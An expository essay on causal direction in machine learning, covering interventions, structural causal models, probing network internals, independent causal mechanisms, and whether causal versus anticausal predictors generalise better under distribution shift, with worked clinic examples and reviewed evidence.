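# Causal direction in learned representations: whether networks reveal what causes what, and why it matters for generalising to unseen inputs

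## What is causal direction, and what would it mean for a network to reveal it?

Causal direction determines which of two related things changes when someone intervenes to change the other. For example, an infectious disease causes fever, so infecting a person tends to raise their temperature, but lowering their temperature with a drug does not remove the infection. Medicine and economics depend on this asymmetry because it determines which actions work.

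A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes until the program's outputs fit a large set of examples. Usually the examples record only what occurs together. They might show that a disease and fever tend to occur in the same patients, but not which one causes the other. This raises the question of whether anything inside the trained network reflects the fact that the disease causes the fever, and how anyone could check. The question can be understood in three ways, and a result that answers one version may not answer the other two. Some vocabulary from statistics helps to distinguish them.

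### Association and intervention

Two variables are associated when knowing the value of one helps predict the value of the other. In a hypothetical clinic, 10% of patients have a disease. Fever occurs in 80% of patients with the disease and 5% of those without it, so 12.5% of all patients have fever, and 64% of patients with fever have the disease.

The joint distribution is the full list of how often each combination occurs, and there are two ways to build it, starting from the disease or starting from the fever. For patients who have both:

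- P(disease) × P(fever | disease) = 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08
- P(fever) × P(disease | fever) = 0.125 × 0.64 = 0.08

The same holds for any two variables, since P(x)P(y|x) = P(y)P(x|y), and Bayes' theorem converts the factors on one side into those on the other. Shachter and Heckerman (2013), in *A Backwards View for Assessment*, draw the two factorisations as diagrams with opposite arrows and point out that both represent the same distribution. With n variables, there are n! possible orderings for the factorisation. A researcher with unlimited patient records but no other information could draw the arrow either way and describe the records equally well.

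The computer scientist Judea Pearl built much of the modern theory of causation on this point. As Pearl (2009) explains in *Causal inference in statistics*, nothing in the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases indicates whether curing the symptoms would cure the disease. Standard probability theory cannot even express the fact that symptoms do not cause diseases.

Common measures of association are symmetric, so they cannot show which variable causes the other. The correlation of X with Y equals the correlation of Y with X. Mutual information, the amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, is also the same in both orders. *Causality for Machine Learning* (Schölkopf, 2019) gives the example of a web shop that recommends a laptop to a customer who is looking for a laptop rucksack. The two purchases are equally informative about each other, but the recommendation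 makes little sense because owning a laptop is what makes people want the rucksack. Cosine similarity, a standard way to compare two concepts inside a network, is symmetric too. It treats each concept as a vector and computes cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u||v|), which stays the same when u and v are swapped.

Even if a measure depends on the order of two variables, that alone doesn't show which one causes the other. In the clinic, P(fever | disease) is 0.80 and P(disease | fever) is 0.64. The ratio of the two always equals P(fever)/P(disease), so they differ only because fever is more common than the disease.

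Intervention distinguishes cause from effect. To intervene on a variable is to set it to a value from outside, rather than observe that value. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) uses intervention to define X as having a causal effect on Y if there are two values x and x′ such that setting X to x gives Y a different distribution than setting X to x′. Pearl writes the act of setting X to x as do(X = x).

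In the clinic example, suppose experimenters could give people the disease or protect them from it. Under do(disease = present), 80% would have a fever, and under do(disease = absent), 5% would. If the experimenters instead controlled the fever, with a heated room or a drug, 10% would have the disease under both do(fever = present) and do(fever = absent). Observing a fever without intervening, by contrast, raises the probability of disease from 10% to 64%.

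Two variables can also be associated because they share a common cause, called a confounder, even though neither causes the other. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give an example with two genes whose activity correlates equally strongly with some trait of an organism. Gene A causes the trait, while gene B only shares a cause with it. Both genes are good predictors of the trait, and passive measurements can't distinguish them. But knocking out gene A reduces the trait, while knocking out gene B has no effect on it.

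The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed the principle that whenever two variables are statistically dependent, a third variable influences both and accounts for the dependence. This third variable can be one of the original two, in which case one causes the other. For example, stork numbers and human birth rates correlate across European countries, and the principle allows three basic explanations: storks bring babies, babies attract storks, or something like economic development drives both. Without further assumptions, observational data on the two variables fit all three equally well.

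Pearl argues that a variable that correlates with both the supposed cause and the supposed effect is not necessarily a confounder. A variable on the path from cause to effect also correlates with both, without confounding them.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of assignments, one for each variable, in which a function computes the variable from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise term stands for everything the model leaves out. For the clinic there are two lines:

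- Disease := U₁
- Fever := f(Disease, U₂)

Here U₁ makes the disease present with probability 0.10. U₂ is a random number between 0 and 1, and f returns a fever if U₂ is below 0.80 for a patient with the disease, or below 0.05 for a patient without it. The symbol ":=" comes from programming and marks the asymmetry, because an assignment, unlike an ordinary equation, cannot be rearranged to solve for a variable on the right-hand side.

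The standard form of the model assumes that the noise terms are independent of each other. If U₁ and U₂ were dependent, then by Reichenbach's principle something would have to explain the dependence, and the model would be missing a confounder.

Intervening on a variable means replacing its line with a constant and leaving every other line unchanged. Under do(fever = absent), the second line becomes Fever := absent. The first line doesn't include fever, so the probability of disease stays at 10%. If the model is drawn with an arrow from each cause to its effect, the intervention deletes every arrow that points into the variable.

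The textbook chapter *Cause-Effect Models* gives an example with continuous quantities. The cause C follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the effect E is four times C plus noise of variance 1. Setting C to 2 gives E a mean of 8, and setting it to 3 gives E a mean of 12. Setting E to any value leaves the distribution of C unchanged. The chapter compares this to whitening someone's teeth, which does not change their smoking habits. Observing that E is 2, however, moves the best estimate of C from 0 to 8/17, or about 0.47.

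The example also shows how little the raw data constrain the model. A reversed model could draw E first, from a normal distribution with variance 17, then compute C as 4/17 of E plus independent noise of variance 1/17. It would generate the same joint distribution as the original model but give the wrong answer for every intervention.

### Inside a network

Now suppose a hospital trains a network on its records. The network takes a patient's temperature reading and other measurements, and outputs a probability that the patient has the disease.

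The network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, between its input and its output. A representation is a pattern of activations that stands for something in the input. An internal variable is a unit, a direction or a subspace of the activations that researchers treat as one quantity. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses "representation" more narrowly, for the result of applying a further map that puts the activations into a more convenient coordinate system. In the diagnostic network, for example, one internal variable in an early layer might track fever, and another in a later layer might track the disease.

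Researchers usually find such variables with a probe. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) describe a probe as a simple function, typically linear, trained on the activations to predict something a person can interpret. The function should be simple because a sufficiently complicated probe could compute the variable on its own, and would then reveal little about the network.

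Causal direction matters in practice when the hospital sends its network elsewhere. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on, and out-of-distribution generalisation means performing well despite that difference. Networks often fail to do this. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) mention a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that became less accurate in clinics in Thailand because of socio-economic factors. They argue that to handle such changes, a model needs the causal mechanisms behind associations as well as the associations themselves. Their argument relies on the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which is roughly that how a disease produces fever can stay the same while the frequency of the disease changes.

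### Three meanings of the question

With a network in the picture, "which way does the arrow run between disease and fever?" has more than one subject.

| Meaning | The claim in the fever example | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the world | Disease causes fever in patients | Experiments on patients, or patient data plus causal assumptions |
| Direction as content | The network holds an internal record that disease causes fever | Probes for the causal relation itself, and tests of whether changing the record changes the answers |
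| Direction of computation | The network's fever variable drives its disease variable | Interventions on the network's internal variables |

When a network predicts an attribute from features that the attribute causes, the causal direction inside the network is the opposite of the direction in the world. There is no contradiction, because the network's inputs are distinct from the features they represent. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) treats an algorithm's inputs as causes of its output even in this case. It uses separate symbols for an object's true feature and the corresponding number that goes into the algorithm.

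In the clinic example, this separation gives a single chain: disease → fever → temperature reading → the network's fever variable → the network's disease variable. The first "disease" is the patient's condition, and the last is a quantity in a computer. If someone types 40°C into a healthy person's record, the network's disease variable goes up but the person remains healthy.

Predicting a cause from its effect is called anticausal prediction, and it is routine in medicine. *Directed Acyclic Graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling* (2020) discusses a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease from the concentration of tau protein in the cerebrospinal fluid, which the disease raises. Shachter and Heckerman observed the same reversal in expert systems, programs that reason from hand-written rules. MYCIN, one of the earliest, stored its medical knowledge as "if evidence,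 then hypothesis" because the program used it in that order, although hypotheses such as illnesses usually cause the evidence.

**Causal direction in the world** is a fact about patients, and a network gives at best indirect evidence of it. One could treat the network's activations as data and look for statistical traces that differ between causes and effects. But because the two factorisations are symmetric, inferring direction from those traces requires an assumption from outside the data. Pearl states that behind every causal conclusion is a causal assumption that observational studies cannot test. So when someone claims to have read a real-world direction off a network, we need to find the assumption and judge whether it is plausible in that case.

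**Direction as content.** A network might also contain a record of what causes what, as a medical textbook does, and that record could be false. For example, a language model trained on texts that all blamed night air for malaria could learn a consistent but mistaken record. The diagnostic network doesn't need such a record. To output 64% for a feverish patient, it needs only P(disease | fever), not information about what would happen if someone gave the patient a drug. Excellent diagnoses are therefore not evidence that the network has learned what causes what.

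Finding both concepts in a network is little evidence that it represents which one causes the other. If one probe reads off fever and another reads off disease, they show that the network represents both, but not that it represents disease as the cause of fever. Li and colleagues' proposed criteria for when a network contains a "world model" cover only representing the state of the world, and explicitly leave out the effects of actions. Evidence that a network represents causal direction has to target the relation itself. For example, a probe might separate causes from effects across many pairs of things, including pairs absent from the probe's training.

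Even a successful probe of this sort may be picking up something shallower than causal direction. If the input is text and causes usually come first in the sentence, the probe could succeed using word order alone. Li and colleagues guard against part of this problem by counting a world model as learned only if no equally simple function could compute it directly from the input.

Researchers can establish the **direction of computation** in a network far more easily than doctors can establish what causes what in a patient. A network already has the form of a structural causal model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) sets out the standard correspondence, in which hidden states are variables, layers are assignments and the computation graph is the causal graph. For a small network, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes this as H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂), where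 X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are hidden activations and Y is the output. The model has no internal noise, so the input and the intervention determine everything that follows, and an experimenter can repeat the run at will.

Setting a neuron to zero is an intervention, and so is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses the term "causal testing" for the general procedure of changing an internal signal and measuring the resulting change in behaviour.

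Probes cannot replace interventions. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a language model whose activations at one layer accurately predict whether it will refuse a request. This shows that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer produces the refusal, because of possible confounding. An earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both. Likewise, in the diagnostic network, the fever variable could predict the disease variable merely because both depend on the patient's pulse. Intervening on the layer's activations or the fever variable would distinguish causation from confounding, but only for the prompts or patients tested.

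In a network that computes layer by layer, however, a later layer cannot affect an earlier one within a single pass. The wiring therefore determines which of two variables in different layers could affect the other, and the experiment only shows whether it does and how strongly. The choice of task sets the network's input and output. If we train a second network on the same hospital records to predict fever from a confirmed diagnosis, its computation will run from disease to fever, as causation does in the world. The direction changes only because we swapped the input and output columns, so we learn nothing new about patients from it.

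## Why should causal direction matter for inputs unlike the training data?

If a hospital's future patients resemble its past ones, a network that learned P(disease | fever) from enough records will keep giving good answers, whether the disease causes the fever or the fever causes the disease. Causal direction starts to matter when the patients change, because only some of the associations the network learned will still hold. Bernhard Schölkopf, a machine learning researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, has argued since 2011 that causal direction helps predict which ones will last.

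In his 2019 essay, Schölkopf traces the idea to a story, which he calls an urban legend, about a network that learned to classify tanks in photographs. The network used the weather or the time of day, which correlated with the type of tank only because of how the pictures were collected. He hoped that a classifier built on causal mechanisms would avoid this kind of failure. But he and his collaborators noticed that most classifiers do anticausal prediction, which means they infer a cause from its effects. So they asked how changes in the data affect anticausal prediction and causal prediction, where the input causes the output. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) gives answers for the simplest setting, with one cause, one effect and no confounder.

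### Independent causal mechanisms

The joint distribution of a cause C and its effect E factors equally well into P(C)P(E|C) or P(E)P(C|E), so the argument that causal direction matters needs an assumption from outside the data. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that P(E|C), which they call the mechanism, is independent of P(C), the distribution of causes. The mechanism is the process that turns a given cause into an effect, including any noise.

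Schölkopf and von Kügelgen illustrate the assumption with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland, where higher altitude causes lower temperatures. The two countries have stations at different heights, so P(altitude) and the joint distribution of altitude and temperature differ between them. P(temperature | altitude) should be nearly the same in both, since it reflects the physics of how air cools with height. But P(altitude | temperature) can differ. If one country had hardly any stations above 2,000 metres, a cold reading there would come from a lower altitude, on average, than the same reading in the other.

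"Independent" doesn't mean that altitude and temperature are statistically independent, which they clearly aren't. It describes a relation between two parts of the causal model, and Schölkopf and von Kügelgen split it into two claims:

- **Influence:** changing one part leaves the other as it was. Moving every station 300 metres uphill does not alter how air cools.
- **Information:** knowing one part is no help in working out the other. A list of all the altitudes, without temperatures, doesn't reveal the rate of cooling.

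The claim about influence matters for changes in the data, and the claim about information matters for learning from unlabelled examples. Schölkopf and colleagues (2021) define "no information" precisely by imagining each part written as a string of bits. The parts are independent if compressing the strings together saves no space over compressing them separately. No program can find the shortest compression in general, so this definition makes the assumption precise but doesn't provide a way to test it.

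With more than two variables, the joint distribution splits into one factor for each variable given its direct causes:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | causes of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | causes of Xₙ)

The principle of independent causal mechanisms is that none of these factors influences or carries information about the others. Parts of it are much older than machine learning. Schölkopf notes that in 1944 the economist Trygve Haavelmo assumed that changing one equation in a causal model leaves the others unchanged.

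If the principle holds from cause to effect, it will usually fail from effect to cause. Both factors of the reversed split contain both of the original ingredients:

- P(E) = sum over all values c of P(c)P(E|c)
- P(C|E) = P(C)P(E|C) / P(E)

So a change in P(C) alone will generally move P(E) and P(C|E) together.

### Sparse mechanism shift

Because causal mechanisms are independent, one can change without the others changing. Under the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which Schölkopf and colleagues state in the 2021 paper, a small change in the distribution usually comes from a change in one or a few of the causal factors, not all of them.

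In a hypothetical clinic, fever occurs in 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. Half the patients are ill during an epidemic, but only a tenth are afterwards. The illness raises body temperature exactly as before.

| Quantity | Half the patients ill | A tenth ill |
|---|---|---|
| *Split from cause to effect* | | |
| Patients who are ill | 50% | 10% |
| Ill patients with fever | 90% | 90% |
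| Healthy patients with fever | 10% | 10% |
| *Split from effect to cause* | | |
| Patients with fever | 50% | 18% |
| Feverish patients who are ill | 90% | 50% |
| Fever-free patients who are ill | 10% | 1.2% |

Three numbers describe the clinic completely in either the causal or the reversed split. When the epidemic ends, all three change in the reversed split, but only the share of patients who are ill needs updating in the causal one.

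Schölkopf and colleagues present the hypothesis as a consequence of independent mechanisms, but it is a stronger claim. Mechanisms that don't influence each other could still all change at once, each for its own reason, as they might when a hospital sells its software on another continent. The hypothesis covers only "small" changes, and it is hard to say what would refute it unless smallness can be measured without counting how many mechanisms changed. It seems best to treat it as a working assumption about how the world tends to behave.

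### Predicting an effect from its cause

Suppose a network predicts fever from a confirmed diagnosis. Its input X is the cause and its output Y is the effect, so it has to learn the mechanism, P(Y|X). If the mechanism is independent of the input distribution, a shift from P(X) to P′(X) gives no reason to expect the mechanism to change, and P′(Y|X) = P(Y|X). Statisticians call a change in P(X) alone covariate shift. The clinic's network can keep predicting fever in 90% of the ill after the epidemic, without adjustment.

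Schölkopf and colleagues describe a program that predicts from a genomic sequence how a cell will splice it, meaning which pieces the cell will cut out and which it will join. The sequences and their statistics vary between species. If the basic splicing machinery has not changed during evolution, a program that has learned how that machinery works in one species should also work on other species.

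They also warn against reading too much into the equation. P(Y|X) may be the same everywhere, but a network only estimates it from finite data, which came mostly from the common inputs. Suppose the true mechanism is Y = X², and all the training inputs lie between 0 and 1. The best straight line through such data is Y = X − 1/6, which is never off by more than 1/6 in that range. A learner biased towards simple functions might well fit this line. At X = 3 the line gives 2.8 and the true value is 9, even though the prediction runs from cause to effect and the mechanism has not changed.

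Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf write in *Generalization in anti-causal learning* that extrapolating beyond the range of the training data requires two assumptions. The first is that natural mechanisms are continuous, and the second is that a model fitting the mechanism within that range has approximately identified it rather than just imitated it there. They expect good extrapolation in the causal direction if both assumptions hold. Independence of mechanisms doesn't establish either assumption.

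A shift in the outputs is harder to deal with. Suppose the clinic learns only that the share of patients with fever has fallen from 50% to 18%. Fewer patients may be ill, as in the table. Or half may still be ill, but everyone now takes a drug that suppresses 64% of all fevers, leaving fever in 32.4% of the ill and 3.6% of the healthy. Either change would produce the same 18%. The network's prediction of fever in 90% of the ill remains correct if fewer patients are ill, but should be 32.4% if the drug is responsible.

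No amount of data on the frequency of fever can show whether the cause or the mechanism has changed, because fever here is only present or absent. For continuous measurements, Schölkopf and colleagues sketch some ways to find out, using an additive noise model, in which the effect is a function of the cause plus independent noise. They describe these as rough ideas.

### Predicting a cause from its effect

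The standard example of anticausal prediction is reading handwritten digits. Someone intends to write a 7, and that intention moves the hand, which produces an image. The label Y causes the image X, and the network predicts Y from X. The mechanism is P(X|Y), how people draw each digit, but the network has to estimate P(Y|X), which also depends on how common each digit is.

Suppose people make a certain slanted stroke nine times as often when they mean to write a 7 as when they mean to write a 1, and never for any other digit. If 7s and 1s are equally common in the training data, a digit with that stroke is a 7 with probability 0.9. On a set of forms with nine 1s for every 7, the probability is 0.5, even though people's handwriting hasn't changed. The numbers are the same as in the clinic example, with the intention to write a 7 in place of illness and the stroke in place of fever.

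Whether a digit task is anticausal depends on where the labels came from, even though the images could be identical in each case. In the 2021 paper, Schölkopf and colleagues describe three ways to make such a dataset. If a researcher gives a writer a list of digits to draw, the label causes the image and the task is anticausal. If the writer chooses which digit to draw and also records the label, that choice causes both the image and the label, so the task is confounded. If a researcher shows existing images to a person who names the digits, the image causes the label and the task is causal.

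#### Repairing the predictor

When only the outputs shift, the anticausal case has a simple solution. The mechanism P(X|Y) is unchanged, so one combines it with the new P′(Y) using Bayes' rule. For the clinic after the epidemic:

P′(ill | fever) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5

The clinic can do this even with a finished network that outputs only P(ill | fever) = 0.9, provided that output was accurate for the old patients. A probability of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1. Before taking a temperature, the odds of illness were 1 to 1 in the epidemic and are 1 to 9 now. They are nine times lower, so the clinic divides the network's odds by nine and gets 1 to 1, or a probability of 0.5.

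This calculation requires the new share of ill patients. If the clinic has new temperatures but no new diagnoses, it has to work backwards from the share of patients with fever. If p is the share who are ill, then 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.18, so p = 0.1. This works only if fever rates differ between ill and healthy patients, because otherwise every value of p would fit equally well. For tasks with many possible labels, Schölkopf and colleagues give the general condition that no two distributions of the cause may produce the same distribution of the effect.

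The clinic also has to know that the mechanism is unchanged. If the drug explains the 18%, P(ill | fever) is still 0.9, because the drug suppresses fever equally in both groups, and adjusting it to 0.5 would make a correct answer wrong. The original network would still be wrong about patients without fever, since it would put their chance of illness at 10% when 41% of them are now ill. The drug also makes the network that predicts fever inaccurate, although the diagnosis of feverish patients stays correct. If the 18% instead reflects a fall in the number of ill patients, the network that predicts fever remains accurate and the one that predicts illness does not.

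#### Inputs outside the training range

Bayes' rule corrects for how common each digit is, but it doesn't help with kinds of images that are missing from the training data. Kilbertus and colleagues point out that a label such as 7 covers many different intentions a writer may have, including putting a dash through the stem. A network trained only on plain 7s may later receive dashed ones, and people will expect it to label them 7 too.

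They argue that extrapolating like this is harder in the anticausal direction because inverting a simple process can be difficult. Multiplying two large primes is easy, for instance, but no one knows a fast way to factor the product. In many physical problems, a tiny error in measuring the effect leads to a huge error in the inferred cause. They propose keeping a model of the causal direction and using it to check possible causes. To classify a picture of a cat, a program could render known objects from every angle until one reproduced the picture. An ordinary network would suggest which objects to try first.

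They prove that this always works with a perfect causal model and a finite list of causes, though the proof amounts to trying every cause on the list. The hard part is then getting the causal model. They also concede that anticausal learning often works very well. Recovering a label is much easier than recovering the writer's full state of mind, and with enough training data a network can approximate even a complicated inverse, as long as new inputs come from the same distribution.

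Schölkopf extends the argument to adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker has altered imperceptibly to make a classifier fail. In the 2019 essay he suggests that they might be impossible for causal prediction, "or at least harder to find". His evidence is a successful defence for image classifiers that models how each class generates its images. This suggests a causal model can help an anticausal classifier, but it isn't a comparison of causal with anticausal tasks. The quadratic example above is also a reason for doubt, since an attacker can exploit a poor approximation to a mechanism just as easily as a poor approximation to its inverse. The 2021 paper acknowledges this in a footnote.

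### Learning from unlabelled data

Labels are expensive, so researchers often use semi-supervised learning, which trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The unlabelled examples improve the estimate of P(X). Schölkopf argues that whether they also improve the estimate of P(Y|X) depends on causal direction.

If X causes Y, then P(X) carries no information about the mechanism P(Y|X), so more unlabelled inputs should not help in learning it. For example, a million diagnoses without temperatures don't reveal how often the illness causes fever. If Y causes X, then P(X) and P(Y|X) both depend on P(Y) and P(X|Y), so learning about one can narrow down the other. In the clinic, suppose we know that 0.9 of ill patients and 0.1 of healthy patients have a fever, but not the share of patients who are ill, p. Then P(fever) = 0.1 + 0.8p and P(ill | fever) = 0.9p / (0.1 + 0.8p), so an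 accurate measure of how many patients have a fever gives p, and therefore P(ill | fever), without any further diagnoses.

The same is true of continuous quantities. Suppose there is no noise, the cause is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the effect is its square. The causes alone give no information about the squaring, since an even spread is compatible with any curve. The effects, however, pile up near 0, with density 1/(2√e) at the value e. The inverse rule, from effect to cause, is the square root, whose slope at e is also 1/(2√e). Someone who saw only the effects and assumed an even spread of causes could therefore reconstruct the inverse exactly. Schölkopf reports that he, Povilas Daniušis and others had already proved a more general result in 2010. For noiseless increasing functions, if a particular measure of dependence between input and mechanism is zero in the causal direction,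 it is strictly positive in the anticausal one.

The prediction fits the assumptions that researchers already used to justify semi-supervised learning. One common assumption is that inputs in the same cluster share a label. This makes sense for anticausal tasks, since images of 7s would form a cluster because their writers all intended to write a 7. Schölkopf and his co-authors compared the prediction with published benchmark results, which supported it on a small number of datasets.

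Robustness to changes in P(X) therefore trades off against the usefulness of unlabelled data. If P(X) and P(Y|X) are independent, P(Y|X) should stay the same when P(X) changes, but unlabelled data don't help estimate it because they only provide information about P(X).

The claim that unlabelled data are useless in the causal direction applies only to estimating P(Y|X). Unlabelled data could still be used to find where accuracy is needed. In the straight-line example, a user who saw a batch of unlabelled inputs near 3 would learn nothing about squaring, but would know that the line was about to be used outside the range it was fitted to. Schölkopf and colleagues also show that extra outputs, as opposed to extra inputs, can help even in the causal case if the noise is additive and some further conditions hold.

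### Predictors that use both causes and effects

Most real inputs contain a mixture. A hospital may know how heavily a patient was exposed to a virus (C), want to predict the severity of the infection (Y), and have a temperature reading (E). Suppose C causes Y and Y causes E:

- C has variance 1
- Y = C + N₁, where the noise N₁ has variance 1
- E = Y + N₂, where the noise N₂ has variance 1

All the noise is independent and normally distributed with mean 0. Predicting Y from C alone leaves an error of N₁, with a mean square of 1. The best predictor from both C and E is 0.5C + 0.5E. Its error is 0.5N₁ − 0.5N₂, with a mean square of (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. Leaving out the effect, E, therefore doubles the mean squared error on data like the training data.

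Now suppose the hospital buys cheap thermometers, and the variance of N₂ rises to 9. The mixed predictor's error becomes (1 + 9)/4 = 2.5, while the error of the predictor that uses C alone stays at 1. The two errors are equal when (1 + v)/4 = 1, so the variance v of the noise in E must be 3. The table gives the mean squared errors for this change and two others. It also includes the best predictor from E alone, ⅔E.

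| What changes after training | C alone | 0.5C + 0.5E | ⅔E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Noise in E rises to variance 9 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| Variance of C rises to 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Noise in Y rises to variance 9 | 9 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

If only the distribution of the exposures, C, changes, the mixed predictor keeps its advantage because its error doesn't depend on C. The purely anticausal predictor becomes less accurate because it relies on an estimate of how severe infections generally are, and that severity has changed.

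If the mechanism that produces Y becomes noisier, the purely causal predictor does worst by a wide margin, because exposure no longer determines severity very well and temperature still tracks it. The purely anticausal predictor, which had the largest error after each of the other two changes, now has the smallest. So a rule to use only causes protects against changes in how the effects come about, and leaves the predictor exposed to changes in how Y itself comes about. **Which predictor is more robust depends on which mechanism changes.**

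In the 2021 paper, Schölkopf and colleagues formalise this dependence by defining a predictor's out-of-distribution risk as its largest expected error over a set of distributions, each produced by an allowed intervention on the causal model. The mixed predictor's error is unbounded if the set contains arbitrary changes to the noise in E, which makes C alone the safer choice, but the mixed predictor does better if the set contains only changes to C. Methods such as invariant risk minimisation train predictors to hold across several observed environments, but someone still has to decide what else might change. If the observed environments don't cover the possible ones, the additional error can be arbitrarily large.

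Sometimes we have good reason to expect a particular change in the data, and that can justify using only causal features. Schölkopf gives the example of a bank that scores loan applicants on features including their current debt and their address. Applicants can raise their score by paying off debt, which probably makes them more likely to repay the loan, or by moving to a richer neighbourhood, which probably doesn't. Once people know about the score, the link between address and repayment is likely to weaken, so it makes sense for the bank to use only features that cause repayment.

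Dropping the effects also discards useful information. With the cheap thermometers, the best predictor is 0.9C + 0.1E, whose error of 0.9 is slightly lower than that of C alone. The old predictor failed because it gave the temperature too much weight. A hospital with some new labelled records could refit the weights instead.

### How safe is the assumption?

The weather stations are an easy case because Austria and Switzerland are neighbours. Nairobi lies at about 1,800 metres and is far warmer than an Alpine village at that height. P(temperature | altitude) holds only for places that are alike in latitude, among other things. Latitude is also a cause of temperature, and the mechanism is stable once the model includes it. The principle therefore depends on a suitable list of variables, and any failure can be blamed on a missing variable. Schölkopf writes in the 2019 essay that suitable high-level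 variables, for which a simple causal model can stand in for the underlying physics, are "probably the exception rather than the rule".

The way people collect data can also break the pattern. Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge cases, described by Amos Storkey in 2009, in which P(C) and P(E|C) both change. In one of them, the effect influences which cases are collected. Suppose half the people in a city are ill, with fever in 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy as before, and its hospital admits everyone with a fever but only a tenth of those without. Of those admitted, 83% are ill, and 99% of the ill and 53% of the healthy have a fever. P(ill) and both fever rates have changed, although the illness causes fever just as it did before. But P(ill | fever) is still 0.9, and P(ill | no fever) is still 0.1. Selection on fever therefore leaves the anticausal predictor correct and makes the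 causal one wrong, the opposite of what one would expect from the argument.

Some mechanisms adapt to their inputs. In the 2012 paper, Schölkopf and colleagues argue that independence is plausible for natural mechanisms that work the same way whatever their input. Many mechanisms don't fit that description. Schölkopf's example of an extreme violation is a virtual-reality headset. Ordinary vision relies on objects staying as they are when the viewer moves, but the headset tracks the viewer's head and redraws the scene to match, so it can create the illusion of objects that aren't there.

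Adaptation can happen in ordinary settings. If the clinic gives its fever-reducing drug to everyone whenever it has many ill patients, P(fever | ill) falls when P(ill) rises. Both probabilities then differ from those in the training data of a network trained when few patients were ill. Using Bayes' rule to correct only for the new share of ill patients would put the chance of illness in a fever-free patient at 10%, when it is really 41%. Adding the drug policy to the model as a variable can restore independence, provided that someone knows about the policy. Organisms, markets and institutions all regulate themselves in similar ways, so the independence assumption looks safer for the physics of cooling air than for medicine or economics.

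Another objection is that none of this matters if a network is large enough and trained on enough kinds of data. In the 2021 paper, Schölkopf and colleagues concede that bigger models with bigger datasets can often do well on benchmarks for out-of-distribution generalisation in the short term. They reply that nobody can check in advance whether the training data were diverse enough, and that the error on an unseen kind of shift has no upper limit. That is true, but causal predictors have the same weakness. They are safe only against shifts that leave their own mechanism unchanged, and nobody can check in advance that the next shift will do so. How often real shifts leave the mechanism unchanged is an empirical question.

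## Do predictors built on causes generalise better in practice?

The oldest tests of Schölkopf's argument concern his claim that unlabelled data should help anticausal but not causal prediction. In 2012, he and his colleagues tested this by grouping the results of three earlier studies according to causal direction.

### Unlabelled data

They called a data set causal if some of its features cause the target and none is an effect of the target or shares a hidden cause with it. If any feature was an effect of the target or shared a hidden cause with it, they classed the data set as "anticausal or confounded". They classed the rest as unclear. They describe the sorting as subjective, and in practice they accepted a data set as causal if they believed the association between features and target came mainly from the features causing the target.

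| Earlier results | Data sets | Causal sets | Effect of adding unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark chapter of a 2006 textbook | 8 | 1 | No significant gain on the causal set, gains on most anticausal or confounded sets |
| Six classifiers on sets from the UCI repository, a public archive | 26 | 3 | No significant gain on the causal sets, gains on several anticausal or confounded sets |
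| Regression, where the target is a number | 31 | 9 | Usually little gain on the causal sets, smaller errors on all 7 anticausal sets |

The results fit the prediction in every row, but the first two rows contain only four causal sets in total. The benchmark chapter also compared 11 semi-supervised methods with two unrelated classifiers, so a difference could come from the method rather than the unlabelled data. The UCI comparison avoids this problem because it uses self-training, in which a classifier labels the unlabelled examples itself and retrains on them. Without unlabelled examples, self-training is the same as the original classifier.

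The regression results are the strongest. Schölkopf and colleagues sorted these data sets into causal and anticausal before analysing them, then applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the direction of each change and its rank by size. The test gave p = 0.0156 for the seven anticausal sets and p = 0.6523 for the nine causal ones, where p is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if unlabelled data made no difference.

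With seven sets there are 2⁷ = 128 patterns of better and worse, all equally likely under the null hypothesis. A two-sided test counts both extremes, all better and all worse, so the smallest p-value it can give is 2/128 = 0.0156. The result reaches this minimum, but it is fragile. If one of the 15 sets in neither group was really anticausal, and unlabelled data made its error worse by more than it changed any other set's, p would have been about 0.2. The high p-value for the causal sets doesn't show that they had no benefit, and the paper reports no direct test of the difference between the groups.

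### Language tasks

Jin, von Kügelgen, Schölkopf and colleagues (2021) directly compared causal and anticausal prediction on text tasks in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*. They usually treat whatever came first as the cause. People write a summary after reading the article, so summarising is causal prediction. A reviewer has an opinion before writing the review, so inferring the opinion from the review is anticausal.

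Jin and colleagues compared published results and found that unlabelled data improved scores by an average of 0.04 points in 55 results on causal tasks and 1.70 points in 50 results on anticausal tasks (p = 0.011). However, the causal results had a standard deviation of 4.23 points, so many of them rose or fell by several points. The two groups also contain different tasks, studied with different methods. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that selection bias and uneven research effort may have enlarged the gap.

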